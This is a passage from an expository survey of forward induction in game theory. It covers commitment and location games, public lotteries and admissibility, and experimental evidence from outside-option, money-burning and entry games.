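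In the outside-option game, deliberate entry makes player 2 more willing to give the reply player 1 wants, but in the location game, deliberate deviations push the follower towards 0, where the leader doesn't want him.

Catonini's online appendix to *Non-binding agreements and forward induction reasoning* (2015) gives a further reason to expect the equilibrium to last if the firms have agreed on all of it, including how to reply to deviations. Catonini calls a subgame perfect equilibrium strict if every best reply to the others' strategies stays on the equilibrium path, which is true here. Players will follow such an agreement if, after an unexpected move, they stop believing that the deviator is rational before they stop believing in the agreement. An agreement that specifies only the path may fail even with these beliefs, so the four-round check was necessary.

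### Restoring the argument's force

The result changes if we add the location 1 to the first set and leave the second unchanged. The first set then has two equilibria. In the old one, the leader is at 1/9 and gets 71/162. In the new one, both firms are at 1 and she gets 1/2.

Suppose everyone expects her to pick the second set and locate at 4/9, but she picks the first. She has given up a payoff of 319/648, and only the equilibrium at 1 gives her more, so van Damme's criterion applies. The follower should go to 1, so she gains by deviating, and the equilibrium at 4/9 fails.

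The follower still has to assume that the leader expects an equilibrium. If he assumes only that she is rational, he can't rule out that she chooses 1/9 because she expects him to choose 11/36. He might well choose 11/36, since it is his best reply if he thinks she chooses 1 with probability of about one third and 1/9 otherwise. These beliefs support each other, so further rounds of reasoning don't exclude them.

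In this location game, any location is ideal for the leader if the follower is half as far from the centre on the same side, and it then pays her at least 1/2. Rationality alone therefore can't rule out that she would give up a payoff below 1/2 to go there. But it was enough to rule out 1/8 in the duopoly.

Raising the value of the first set also works. If the original first set comes with a grant of 0.06 to the leader, it pays her about 0.498, which is more than she gets at 4/9 but less than 1/2. Subgame perfection alone then rules out her picking the second set and ending up at 4/9. She may still pick the first set because she fears ending up at 4/9, but forward induction can remove that equilibrium. If she turns down 0.498, the follower can infer that she expects one of the three Cournot outcomes, though again only if he assumes that she expects an equilibrium.

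The argument works without any such change in an example from Bizzotto and colleagues. They alter the payoffs so that both firms do slightly better by meeting at the centre than at either end. The leader can commit to any exact location very close to an end, or to the whole stretch in between. That stretch has three equilibria, one at the centre and one at each of its own ends. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, she commits to 0 because she expects that choosing the stretch would lead to one of its ends, where her payoff is lower. But if she does choose the stretch, only the centre gives her more than committing to 0 would have. Bizzotto and colleagues use the example to show that a finer division into intervals can hurt the leader, and van Damme's criterion removes the equilibria in which it does.

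### Choosing the leader's best continuation

Bizzotto and colleagues also propose a more direct remedy. They consider only subgame perfect equilibria in which every subgame has the continuation that is best for the leader. She then gets at least her highest Cournot payoff. The sets cover all her actions, so one of them contains her action from the Cournot equilibrium with that payoff. That action is played in an equilibrium of the set's subgame with the same payoff, so the best continuation there gives her at least as much.

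This is a much stronger requirement than forward induction. In the location game, it removes 4/9 at once and also removes the low-payoff equilibria that survived when the sets overlapped. In the duopoly with three Cournot quantities, it raises her guarantee from zero to 0.625.

However, nothing the leader does gives the follower a reason to expect her favourite continuation. In Myerson's terms, the rule that the firms play it is a way of selecting an equilibrium rather than a refinement of what rationality means, and it always favours the leader. The follower gets 325/648 when the leader is at 4/9 and 324/648 at any Cournot outcome, so he slightly prefers the equilibrium that the rule discards. The difference is larger in the original duopoly, where the commitment structure that is best for him holds the leader to 5/18 and earns him about 0.217. If the firms always play her best continuation,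 no structure earns him more than his Cournot profit of about 0.124.

The rule doesn't fully settle what the firms should do in the location game either, because the leader is indifferent between 0, 1/2 and 1. If the firms try to follow the rule but go to opposite ends, each gets −1/2, which is far worse than any payoff they can get at 4/9, so they need a further convention to choose among the three locations.

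The most natural defence of the rule is that the leader can announce her plans. Suppose she picks the second set and says she will locate at the centre. If the follower believes her, locating there is in her interest. But she would want him to believe her even if she meant to stay at 4/9, where she would get 323/648 with him at the centre and 319/648 with him at 7/18. A cautious follower may therefore ignore the announcement, and if she expects him to, 4/9 is still her best location. The rule is easier to defend for firms that are new to each other and can discuss their plans than for firms that have always located at 4/9 and 7/18.

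## Public lotteries and deviations made out of indifference

In the location game, the follower had no reason to change his plans after an unexpected choice, because the subgame it led to had only one equilibrium. Gul and Pearce (1996), in *Forward Induction and Public Randomization*, found that forward induction can also fail when the subgame has several equilibria, including one that would reward player 1 for going in. A random event that both players see after she goes in and before they choose their next actions is enough to make it fail.

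### What a public lottery adds

Their opening example is a close relative of the outside-option game. Player 1 can stay out, which gives each player 7, or go in and play this subgame:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 10 |

Up with Left and Down with Right are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, player 1 plays Up with probability 10/11, player 2 plays Left with probability 1/11, and each has an expected payoff of 10/11. Without a lottery, the usual argument excludes staying out, because going in and playing Down gives player 1 a payoff of at most 1.

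Suppose now that both players see a coin toss after she goes in. The coin doesn't affect the payoffs, but the players can use it to coordinate, playing Up and Left after heads and Down and Right after tails. Neither gains by deviating, because each pair of actions is an equilibrium. Each expects a payoff of 5.5, which no equilibrium gave them before. With other odds, they can reach any weighted average of the original equilibrium payoffs, so the set of equilibrium payoffs becomes convex. Private randomisation can't do this, because players who randomise separately often fail to match.

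Theorists also add public lotteries to games to ensure that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists. *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information* (Robson, Harris and Reny, 1995) begins with a simple game that has no such equilibrium, then shows that adding a public random event restores existence in that game and in a large class of others.

### Going in without expecting to gain

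If the lottery leads to Up and Left with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise to Down and Right, player 1 expects

$$10\lambda + 1(1-\lambda) = 1 + 9\lambda$$

from going in. At $\lambda = 2/3$ this is exactly 7. Suppose everyone expects player 1 to stay out, and expects the players to follow this lottery if she doesn't. She can't gain by going in, and every draw leads to an equilibrium of the subgame, so this is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

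If she goes in anyway, player 2 can suppose that she expected the same lottery as he did and was indifferent between going in and staying out. He doesn't have to conclude that she slipped or is irrational. When the draw calls for Down and Right, he has no reason to doubt that she will play Down, so he plays Right. This contradicts the premise that a player who turns down a sure payoff must have expected to get more.

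Gul and Pearce themselves raise the objection that player 2 should look for an explanation in which player 1 expected a strict gain. Any $\lambda$ above 2/3 provides one, but player 2 could then infer only that player 1 expects Down and Right less than a third of the time, and this might be one of those times. Van Damme's criterion doesn't help, because many equilibria of the subgame now give player 1 more than 7.

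The draw makes a difference only if it comes after player 1 goes in and before she chooses between Up and Down. If the players see it before she decides whether to go in, they face the original game when she moves, and the usual argument applies. Kohlberg and Mertens drew the tree with player 1 choosing between staying out, Up and Down in a single move. In that tree she would have to commit to Down before seeing the draw, and Down gives her at most 1. The one-move and two-move trees have the same reduced strategic form, so invariance requires treating them alike, but only the two-move tree has room for the lottery.

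### The general result

Gul and Pearce's first proposition covers what they call stage games, which are finite games with perfect recall played over a fixed number of periods. At the start of each period, every player knows all the earlier moves, and nobody sees the others' choices in that period before making their own. In the version with lotteries, all the players also see the same random number at the start of each period, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the other draws.

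An action is "threatening" to a subgame perfect equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

1. It pays the player strictly less than following the equilibrium.
2. It would pay strictly more if the others kept to the equilibrium in the current period and everyone then switched to some other subgame perfect equilibrium.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is forward induction-proof if no player has a threatening action, at the start or in any later subgame. In a game with one period, every Nash equilibrium qualifies, since there is no later play to switch.

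Proposition 1 states that every subgame perfect equilibrium of a stage game with lotteries has the same probability distribution over outcomes as some forward induction-proof equilibrium of that game. The players can always ignore the draws, so this includes every subgame perfect equilibrium of the game without lotteries. The proposition places no restriction on the payoffs.

The proof builds up from short games to longer ones. Suppose a player gets $u^*$ in equilibrium. A threatening action would bring $\ell$, which is less than $u^*$, if play continued as expected, and $h$, which is more, if the others switched. Now let a lottery decide what follows that action, with the better continuation having probability

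$$\lambda = \frac{u^* - \ell}{h - \ell}.$$

The action's payoff is then exactly $u^*$. It is no longer strictly worse than following the equilibrium, so it isn't threatening, and it isn't profitable either. The continuations in the lottery can be forward induction-proof, because the proof covers shorter games first. The lottery changes play only after a deviation, so the outcome stays the same. In the opening example, $\ell$ is 1, $h$ is 10 and $u^*$ is 7, which gives the probability of 2/3.

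Gul and Pearce deliberately chose a test that rejects too much. In another of their examples, player 3 decides whether to burn one unit, and then players 1 and 2 play a game in which player 3 has no move. One equilibrium gives players 1 and 2 a payoff of 5 each and player 3 nothing. The other gives them 1 each and player 3 5. Players 1 and 2 would presumably choose the equilibrium they both prefer whatever player 3 does, so player 3 should burn nothing. Yet the test counts burning as threatening, because player 3 would end up with 4 if it made the others switch. This is a poor reason to reject the equilibrium, since player 3 has no later action to signal. Once lotteries are available, even this test excludes no outcome that subgame perfection allows.

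### Making entry part of the equilibrium

The construction depends on what players believe about a move that nobody is supposed to make, and a critic could call those beliefs contrived. Gul and Pearce answer by letting player 1 make the move occasionally. In the opening example, she can go in 1 per cent of the time, after which the players follow the same lottery. She is willing to do this because she is indifferent between going in and staying out. Player 2 now expects her to go in sometimes, so he needs no special explanation when she does. In the other 99 per cent of games, each player still gets 7.

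Their second proposition extends this to stage games with almost any payoffs. Every subgame perfect equilibrium has a counterpart in the game with lotteries whose outcome probabilities are as close as one likes to the original's. In this counterpart, a player would lose by taking any action they never use, whichever subgame perfect equilibrium followed, so nobody could expect to gain by using such an action as a signal.

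A variant of the opening example shows why the payoffs matter. While player 1 is deciding whether to go in, player 2 can decide to take a sure payoff of $x$ instead of letting the game proceed. The lottery gives him 4 on average if she goes in. If she does so with probability $\varepsilon$, he expects

$$7(1-\varepsilon) + 4\varepsilon = 7 - 3\varepsilon$$

by letting the game proceed. When $x$ is less than 7, he is still willing to do so if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. When $x$ is exactly 7, any chance that she goes in makes him take the sure payoff. No other lottery would help, because the payoffs in the subgame never add up to more than 11, so one that gives her 7 leaves at most 4 for him.

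### The reply from admissibility

A strategy is admissible if it is not weakly dominated. Govindan and Robson (1998), in *Forward induction, public randomization, and admissibility*, examine Gul and Pearce's argument when players must use admissible strategies. They point out that the equilibrium Gul and Pearce construct in a key example relies on an inadmissible strategy, and find that Gul and Pearce's results do not hold under admissibility even if one considers all equilibria.

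The opening example shows the difficulty. Suppose player 1 plans to go in, play Up on two thirds of the draws and play Down on the rest. She gets 7 on average if player 2 matches her on every draw, and less if he doesn't. Staying out always gives her 7, so it weakly dominates this plan. She would be taking a risk with no possible gain, and if player 2 believes she avoids such risks, he can't explain her entry by this plan.

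Hauk and Hurkens report that admissibility restores forward induction in one of Gul and Pearce's examples. A single example is enough to refute a general claim, but it doesn't mean that admissibility restores forward induction wherever there is a lottery. In the opening example, a different lottery meets the requirement. Let the players draw from an urn with 67 red balls and 33 white ones. After a red ball they play Up and Left, and after a white one they randomise as in the subgame's third equilibrium. Player 1 then expects

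$$0.67 \times 10 + 0.33 \times \tfrac{10}{11} = 6.7 + 0.3 = 7,$$

so she is indifferent again. This time both of the plans she might follow after going in are admissible. Up after red and Down after white would pay 7.03 if player 2 chose Left after red and Right after white. Up after both would pay 10 if he always chose Left. She can also go in with a small probability, as before, so that her entry is never a surprise.

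Repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies also fails if the players see the roll of a ten-sided die after player 1 goes in. She might plan to play Down on one of the ten numbers and Up on the others, hoping that player 2 has picked the same number for Right. That would pay her 9.1. Player 2 doesn't know her number. If he thinks all ten are equally likely, he gives Down a probability of 1/10 whatever the die shows. Right then pays him 1 on average and Left pays 0.9, so he always plays Right. If player 1 expects this, she stays out. Each strategy described here is the only best reply to some belief about the others, so no round of deletion removes any of them. Player 1 isn't indifferent here. Player 2 can assume that she went in to gain something and still have good reason to play Right.

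Gul and Pearce point out that going in and playing Down is strictly dominated only when there is no public lottery. With a lottery, Down can be part of a sensible plan as long as the player doesn't play it too often.

Theorists also disagree about whether to require admissibility. Hillas and Kohlberg leave open whether all payoff-maximising choices are rational or only the admissible ones. According to Hauk and Hurkens, Robert Wilson held that admissibility should not decide between separate groups of equilibria, though it may help to choose within a group. Anyone who defends forward induction by repeated deletion can hardly object to requiring admissibility, since that argument already uses weak dominance.

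Man accepts Govindan and Robson's point but adds that allowing players to correlate their strategies still weakens forward induction in general, because it makes more strategies relevant. The urn and the die support this view. Admissibility rules out the lottery in the opening example, but it does not answer the broader objection that a player may enter with a plan that depends on chance.

### Lotteries in the commitment games

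A lottery can only select among equilibria that a subgame already has. If the set the leader turned down has a single equilibrium, every draw leads to it, so the lottery changes nothing. Forward induction failed there because no equilibrium of the unchosen subgame would have rewarded a deviation. In Gul and Pearce's example, one equilibrium would reward a deviation, but the lottery also creates equilibria that give player 1 exactly the payoff she gave up.

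The location game can illustrate both failures. With the location 1 added to the first set, forward induction removed the outcome at 4/9, but a public lottery brings it back. Suppose that after the first set both firms go to 1 with probability 7/8, and otherwise the leader goes to 1/9 and the follower to 0. The leader expects

$$\tfrac78 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac18 \times \tfrac{71}{162} = \tfrac{319}{648},$$

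which is just what she gets at 4/9.

A lottery restores the duopoly equilibrium in which the leader produces 1/3 in the same way. If she picks the second set, the lottery selects the Cournot quantities with probability of about 0.57, and otherwise 1/8 for her and 35/48 for the follower. Her expected payoff is then 11/135, the same amount she gave up by not picking the first set. A rational leader would never pick the second set if she planned to produce 1/8 after every draw, but she might if she planned to produce 1/8 after some draws and 5/11 after others. Admissibility doesn't exclude this plan, because her payoff from the first set would have depended on the follower's output and so was uncertain.

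Forward induction is therefore less secure in the duopoly if the firms can observe a random event between the leader's commitment and production. They usually can, since a published price index or the weather would do. Gul and Pearce regard such events as part of the environment, which theorists leave out of their models just as they leave out players' private randomising devices. It is less clear that the firms would attach the same meaning to the event, especially after a move that neither has seen before. The lottery shows that the low-payoff equilibrium is consistent with rational play, but gives no reason to think that real firms would coordinate on it.

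Other features of a game can also fill the gaps between equilibrium payoffs. Gul and Pearce mention infinitely repeated games with patient players and games where players can talk freely between stages, and they point to a similar analysis of communication through a mediator in Myerson's textbook. Players who can talk can replace the random event with a public lottery of their own. For example, two firms can each name a random digit at the same moment and use the last digit of the sum, so that neither can influence the odds.

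## What people do in experiments

Economists have paid students to play outside-option games, burning-money games and games with entry costs, to find out whether people draw the forward induction inference. The argument relies on assumptions about how player 2 will interpret player 1's move, and experiments can test these assumptions for particular groups of people. The results don't settle what ideally rational players should infer. A participant who stays out when the argument implies she should go in may have reasoned badly, or she may have correctly predicted that her opponent wouldn't understand the move. She may also care about something besides the money, in which case her payoffs differ from the ones the experimenter wrote down.

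Results that agree with forward induction are also hard to interpret. Player 1 may get her favourite outcome after turning down her outside option because people think whoever moves first should win, or because having the option makes her stand out. To test this, an experimenter needs a second version of the game in which Player 1 still moves first and still has an outside option, but Player 2 can't infer what she plans to do from her turning it down.

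### An outside option that should make no difference

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one of two players choose between a certain payoff and playing a Battle of the Sexes game. They found that the outside option changed how people played, but found only limited support for forward induction. They attributed part of the effect to a focal point, an outcome that players expect because something makes it stand out. Giving the option to only one player was enough to draw attention to her favourite outcome.

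*Forward induction and entry deterrence* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2007) reviews earlier experiments, including two versions of a game with different outside options. In the first, the sure payoff was better than anything the player could get from one of her actions, so turning it down ruled out that action. In the second, it wasn't, yet the option affected play in the same way. In the Battle of the Sexes that pays (3, 1) or (1, 3), for example, turning down a sure 2 rules out Down, but turning down a sure 0.5 rules out nothing. If both options help player 1 equally, forward induction can't fully explain the effect. It may still influence play when the sure payoff is high, since forward induction and whatever produces the effect in the second version could each be enough alone.

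*Limitations of dominance and forward induction* (Brandts and Holt, 1995) found support for forward induction only in a very simple game, where it amounts to deleting dominated strategies, and not in two harder games. This fits the difference between the weaker and stronger versions of the argument. Players can fairly easily see that nobody would give up 4 for at most 3, but it is much harder to work out which of several sensible plans an opponent has in mind.

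Shahriar (2014) reports more favourable evidence in *An Experimental Test of the Robustness and the Power of Forward Induction*. Shahriar attributes the limited support in earlier experiments to the focal point that arises when only one player has an option. The new experiment varied this asymmetry, and in one part the game was fully symmetric until the players' own choices made it asymmetric. Shahriar concludes that the forward induction prediction is robust. The rules of a symmetric game can't create a focal point by singling out one player, but a player who has just made a visible choice may still stand out.

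The outside option can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Forward Induction and Other-regarding Preferences Arising from an Outside Option* (Shahriar, 2013) suggests that the payoffs in earlier experiments may have made players care about each other's earnings in ways that hid the effect. With Kohlberg and Mertens's original payoffs, for example, player 2 gets 5 if player 1 stays out and 1 if she goes in and gets the outcome she wants. He may understand her intention and still choose Right out of resentment, which lowers his payoff by only 1.

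Player 1 also has to believe that player 2 will understand her move. Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) asked participants about their reasoning in a Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. Those who moved first often understood what turning down the outside option could signal but weren't confident that the other player would. An experimenter who recorded only their choices could have mistaken this doubt for a failure to understand the argument.

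### Fees that turn bad equilibria into losses

*Loss Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games* (Cachon and Camerer, 1996) reports experiments with a game that has several equilibria, which all the players rank alike. Participants first played inefficient equilibria. When the experimenters charged a fee that made those equilibria lose money, participants coordinated on better ones.

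Coordination improved when players were charged a fee to play, whether the fee was optional or compulsory. Forward induction explains the improvement only when the fee is optional. A sensible player wouldn't pay 6 to earn 5, so anyone who chooses to pay must be aiming for a higher payoff. When everyone has to pay, others can't infer a player's intentions from the payment. Cachon and Camerer propose instead that people expect others to avoid strategies that always lose money.

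Coordination can improve when the fee is compulsory, so it can improve without any inference from a choice. That inference may still play a part when the fee is optional, because forward induction and loss avoidance then favour the same equilibria. The same problem affects an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993), which Brandts and colleagues count as favourable to forward induction. Participants bid for the right to play a coordination game, the price was high enough to rule out the worse equilibria, and they then played the best one. Loss avoidance also predicts this result, because a worse equilibrium would have returned less than participants paid to play.

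In outside-option games where no outcome pays less than zero, loss avoidance is a weaker alternative explanation to forward induction, because it could explain choices only if players treat the sum they turned down as money they already had.

### When the alternative is an equal split

The clearest result against forward induction is also one of the oldest. It comes from *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015), in which 154 students in Bonn played the following game between 1989 and 1990. Player 1 can stay out, in which case she gets 7 points and player 2 gets 4. If she goes in, both players simultaneously choose between an unequal split, which gives her 9 and him 3, and an equal split of 6 each. If their choices differ, both get nothing.

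Player 1 gives up 7 by going in, and she can never get that much by then choosing the equal split. Forward induction therefore predicts that she goes in and the players agree on the unequal split. Harsanyi and Selten's theory predicts that she stays out, as does the intuition that an equal split is the obvious agreement. In each of 50 rounds, a random draw determined whether a pair played the whole game or only the second stage. Playing the second stage alone shows how people played when player 1 had given up nothing.

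Player 1 stayed out in 88 per cent of the 1,883 plays in which she could, and the forward induction outcome occurred in less than 2 per cent. The second stage looked quite different in the two cases:

| | No outside option | After player 1 turned down 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chose the unequal split | 11% | 57% |
| Player 2 chose the unequal split | 4% | 18% |
| Both chose the unequal split | 1% | 13% |
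| Both chose the equal split | 86% | 38% |

Player 1's entry was some evidence of her intentions, and player 2 was more willing to give way after it. But the evidence was too weak to act on. Player 2 does better by accepting the unequal split only if player 1 chooses it more than two thirds of the time, and she chose it 57 per cent of the time. Player 1 gains by entering only if player 2 accepts that split more than seven times in nine. He accepted it 18 per cent of the time, so entering to try for the 9 points earned her about 1.6 on average.

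Player 1 was therefore generally right to stay out, and player 2 was generally right to choose the equal split. In 43 per cent of entries, player 1 went on to choose the equal split, which forward induction rules out for a rational player 1. These results don't refute the argument, because it assumes players know that their opponents are rational and care only about the stated payoffs. But a rational player who expects to meet people like these should ignore it.

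Fairness could explain some of this. If more than two ninths of player 2s would rather get nothing than accept 3 while player 1 gets 9, player 1 can't gain by trying for the 9. Balkenborg and Nagel cite estimates from other bargaining experiments that 40 to 70 per cent of people would refuse such a split. But fairness theories also have an equilibrium in which fair-minded player 1s go in to reach the equal split. Based on experiments in which people share money freely, one might expect about 20 per cent to do this, but only about 5 per cent did. Balkenborg and Nagel suggest that this equilibrium takes too many steps of reasoning, since a player 1 who goes in to be fair has to trust player 2 not to expect an attempt to get the 9.

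A simpler explanation is that player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose either split. Going in is then worth at most 4.5 to her, so she takes the 7. Balkenborg and Nagel find this convincing for their own data, but the same reasoning would also predict staying out in earlier experiments with a symmetric Battle of the Sexes, where forward induction did better. They therefore think the equal split mattered, though the experiment can't show whether this was because people found it fair or because it was the obvious point of agreement. They expect forward induction to do better if the equal split is replaced by one giving player 1 three points and player 2 nine. Theories of fairness based only on final payoffs wouldn't predict that change, because a player 2 who dislikes getting 3 when player 1 gets 9 should refuse that split in either game.

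In some sessions player 1 chose first in the second stage, and in others player 2 did, but neither saw the other's choice. Balkenborg and Nagel found no significant difference between the two orders, which is consistent with Hillas and Kohlberg's view that the order of unseen moves should not matter.

### Burning money

The burning-money argument is harder to follow than the outside-option argument, and early experiments gave it little support. *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages* (Huck and Müller 2005) reports an experiment in which participants burned money only about 6 per cent of the time. The player who could burn money had an advantage when participants played the game in stages, but not when they saw it as a single table of plans. Forward induction was not the reason, because the first player had a similar advantage in a version where she instead chose between two identical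 games, a choice that has no consequences and so can't signal anything. Moving first in time seems to be enough to make the other player give way.

Balkenborg and Nagel mention other experiments in which forward induction predicted well when participants saw a game tree and poorly when they saw a table. Invariance is therefore a poor description of what participants do, although a theorist can still hold that rational players should treat the two alike.

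Burning was much more common among 96 students in Wrocław, who played a version designed to be easier to follow. They saw sets of coloured figures on a screen instead of a payoff table and practised the second stage before meeting the option to burn. Before any deductions, each pair played for these points:

| | Large set | Small set |
|---|---|---|
| Large set | 4, 3 | 7, 5 |
| Small set | 5, 7 | 4, 1 |

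The game deducted one or two points from player 1's earnings, and she could choose to have it deduct one more. With a deduction of one, she is sure of at least 3. With a deduction of two, she gets more than 3 only if she takes the large set and player 2 takes the small one. So if she accepts the extra deduction, player 2 should expect her to take the large set.

Player 1 burned the extra point in 37.5 per cent of rounds. She got her preferred outcome 38 per cent of the time after burning and 12 per cent of the time after not burning. In a control version, a coin toss decided beforehand which of two keys would burn the point, and she pressed one without knowing which it was. She still moved first, but her move no longer revealed her intentions, and burning had much less effect on what either player did next. A first-mover advantage alone can't explain the difference between the two versions.

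An eye-tracker recorded where one participant in each group of six looked. Player 2 looked at the rejected game in 62.5 per cent of rounds when player 1 had chosen deliberately, and in 14 per cent when the coin had decided. So Rubinstein's suspicion that people see burned money as irrelevant doesn't hold for everyone, at least when the screen shows both the chosen and the rejected game.

These figures support only the first half of the theoretical argument, though. In theory, player 1 should burn nothing and still get her favourite outcome every time. When she chose to burn nothing, she got it 12 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the coin determined that nothing was burned. Burning also seems to have left her worse off. The frequencies imply that she earned at most about 0.9 points more in rounds with burning than in rounds without it, before subtracting the one point she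 burned.

Blume, Kriss and Weber (2017) let players send an explicit suggestion about what they would do next along with the decision to burn money. This made the signal easier to understand and gave it the intended effect, but participants burned money far less often when doing so cost even slightly more. This result is consistent with the doubt that Evdokimov and Rustichini found, since a player who isn't sure of being understood has little reason to pay for a signal.

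### Games of perfect information against a computer

In most of these experiments, a surprising move might have been a mistake. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, ruled out that explanation by having 50 students in Groningen play against a computer. The computer's first move often departed from backward induction, but the participants knew that it always played a best response to some plan the participant might have.

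In the first game, the computer can stop and get 3, or continue. If it continues, the participant can stop or continue. If the participant continues, the computer can stop and get 2, or continue again, in which case the participant chooses between two final outcomes. One is better for the participant but bad for the computer, and the other gives the computer 4. By backward induction, the participant should stop at the first opportunity. By forward induction, turning down 3 makes sense for the computer only if it is aiming for 4, so it won't stop at 2. The participant should then continue and, at the end, choose the outcome that is better for them.

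A second game swaps the computer's payoffs of 3 and 2. The computer has now given up only 2 and may be planning to stop at 3, so under forward induction the participant should also stop. Of the 50 participants, 42 continued at least as often in the first game as in the second, which looks like good evidence for forward induction.

But Ghosh and colleagues also used a shortened version of the first game, which begins at the participant's first move. The computer hasn't turned anything down there, so the participant should stop under both principles. If participants continued in the full game because the computer had given up 3, they should have continued less often in the shortened one. Only six did, while twenty-four continued more often.

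The likelier explanation is that participants considered what the computer still had to gain or lose. In the first game, it would have to give up a sure 2 for a chance of 4, and many participants apparently expected it to gamble. In the second, it would have to give up a sure 3, which made the gamble less attractive. Several participants described this reasoning afterwards, while only one described something like forward induction.

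Another pair of games, in which the participant is indifferent between the last two outcomes, gave similar results. Of the 50 participants, 47 continued at least as often in the game where forward induction requires continuing as in the game where it allows either choice. But when Ghosh and colleagues removed the computer's first move from the game where continuing is required, 17 participants continued more often than in the full game and 12 less often. Without the shortened games, they could easily have concluded that participants were using forward induction.

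The stakes were low, at four cents a point on top of a fixed ten euros. The inference was also harder than in an outside-option game, because participants could explain the computer's first move only by supposing that it expected them to make a mistake at the end. The experiment is therefore better evidence about this harder kind of forward induction than about the kind used in outside-option games.

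### Paying part of a cost in advance

Brandts and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to partial commitment. Two firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for one. A firm that enters alone gets 120, a firm that stays out gets 60, and both get nothing if both enter. Before the entry decision, a firm may pay half its entry cost, which it can't recover. If it then stays out, it gets 30 instead of 60.

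In one version, with 36 participants, only the first firm could pay in advance. Paying and then staying out is dominated, so payment signals that the firm will enter, and forward induction predicts that it will have the market to itself. The first firm paid 42 per cent of the time. It had the market to itself 88 per cent of the time when it had paid and 56 per cent when it hadn't.

In the other version, with 72 participants, the second firm can also pay, after seeing whether the first has done so. Forward induction now favours the second firm. The first firm may have paid because it expected the second not to, but the second firm already knows what the first has done, so its payment is a clearer signal. In fact, the first firm captured the market 45 per cent of the time and the second only 15 per cent. Payments in advance nevertheless had a clear effect on which firms entered:

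| Who had paid in advance | First firm entered | Second firm entered |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72% | 36% |
| First firm only | 92% | 23% |
| Second firm only | 51% | 87% |
| Both | 46% | 63% |

When neither firm had paid, the two faced identical payoffs, yet the first was twice as likely to enter as the second. Brandts and colleagues attribute this to a common belief that the first mover has the advantage. That belief also made the second firm's signal unprofitable. When only the second firm had paid, the first still entered about half the time. Entering therefore earned the second firm about 59 on average, slightly less than the 60 it could get safely.

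Participants rarely chose dominated plans, the basic mistake that forward induction rules out. Such plans made up less than 1 per cent of the first firm's choices and about 8 per cent of the second's. But participants often did not rely on others to avoid dominated plans. Almost half the plans for the first firm were to enter whatever the second did, which makes sense only if the second firm might pay and then stay out.

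Participants wrote down complete plans instead of responding to payments they had seen. Brandts and colleagues think this may have weakened the signal, so the effect could be larger when one firm watches the other spend the money.

Paying in advance changes what each action costs but leaves the firm free to enter or stay out, whereas the leader in Bizzotto and colleagues' model rules actions out. Experiments on commitment more often have the leader fix a single action, as in *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), where players invest in stages and see earlier players' investments. Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke (2019) noted that experimental work on the effects of commitment was still scarce. None of the experiments described here lets a leader choose between sets of several actions, so they test forward induction in that setting only indirectly.

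The control version from Wrocław could be adapted to test directly whether followers reason by forward induction. In the duopoly where the leader's second set has a gap, the leader would pick the set in some rounds and a coin toss would decide it in others, and the follower would know which. If followers reason by forward induction, they should produce less when the leader picked the second set, because only then can they rule out that she will produce 1/8. That inference is harder than the one in the Bonn game. Producing 1/8 can earn the leader more than she gave up, so the follower has to notice that she would then prefer a larger quantity.

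The same comparison would be useful in the location game where the set she turns down has only one equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium reply to that set is the same whether the leader or the coin picked it. If followers replied differently in the two cases, the experimenter would have to look for the cause in beliefs about first movers, doubts about the leader's competence or hopes of a payoff unavailable in equilibrium.
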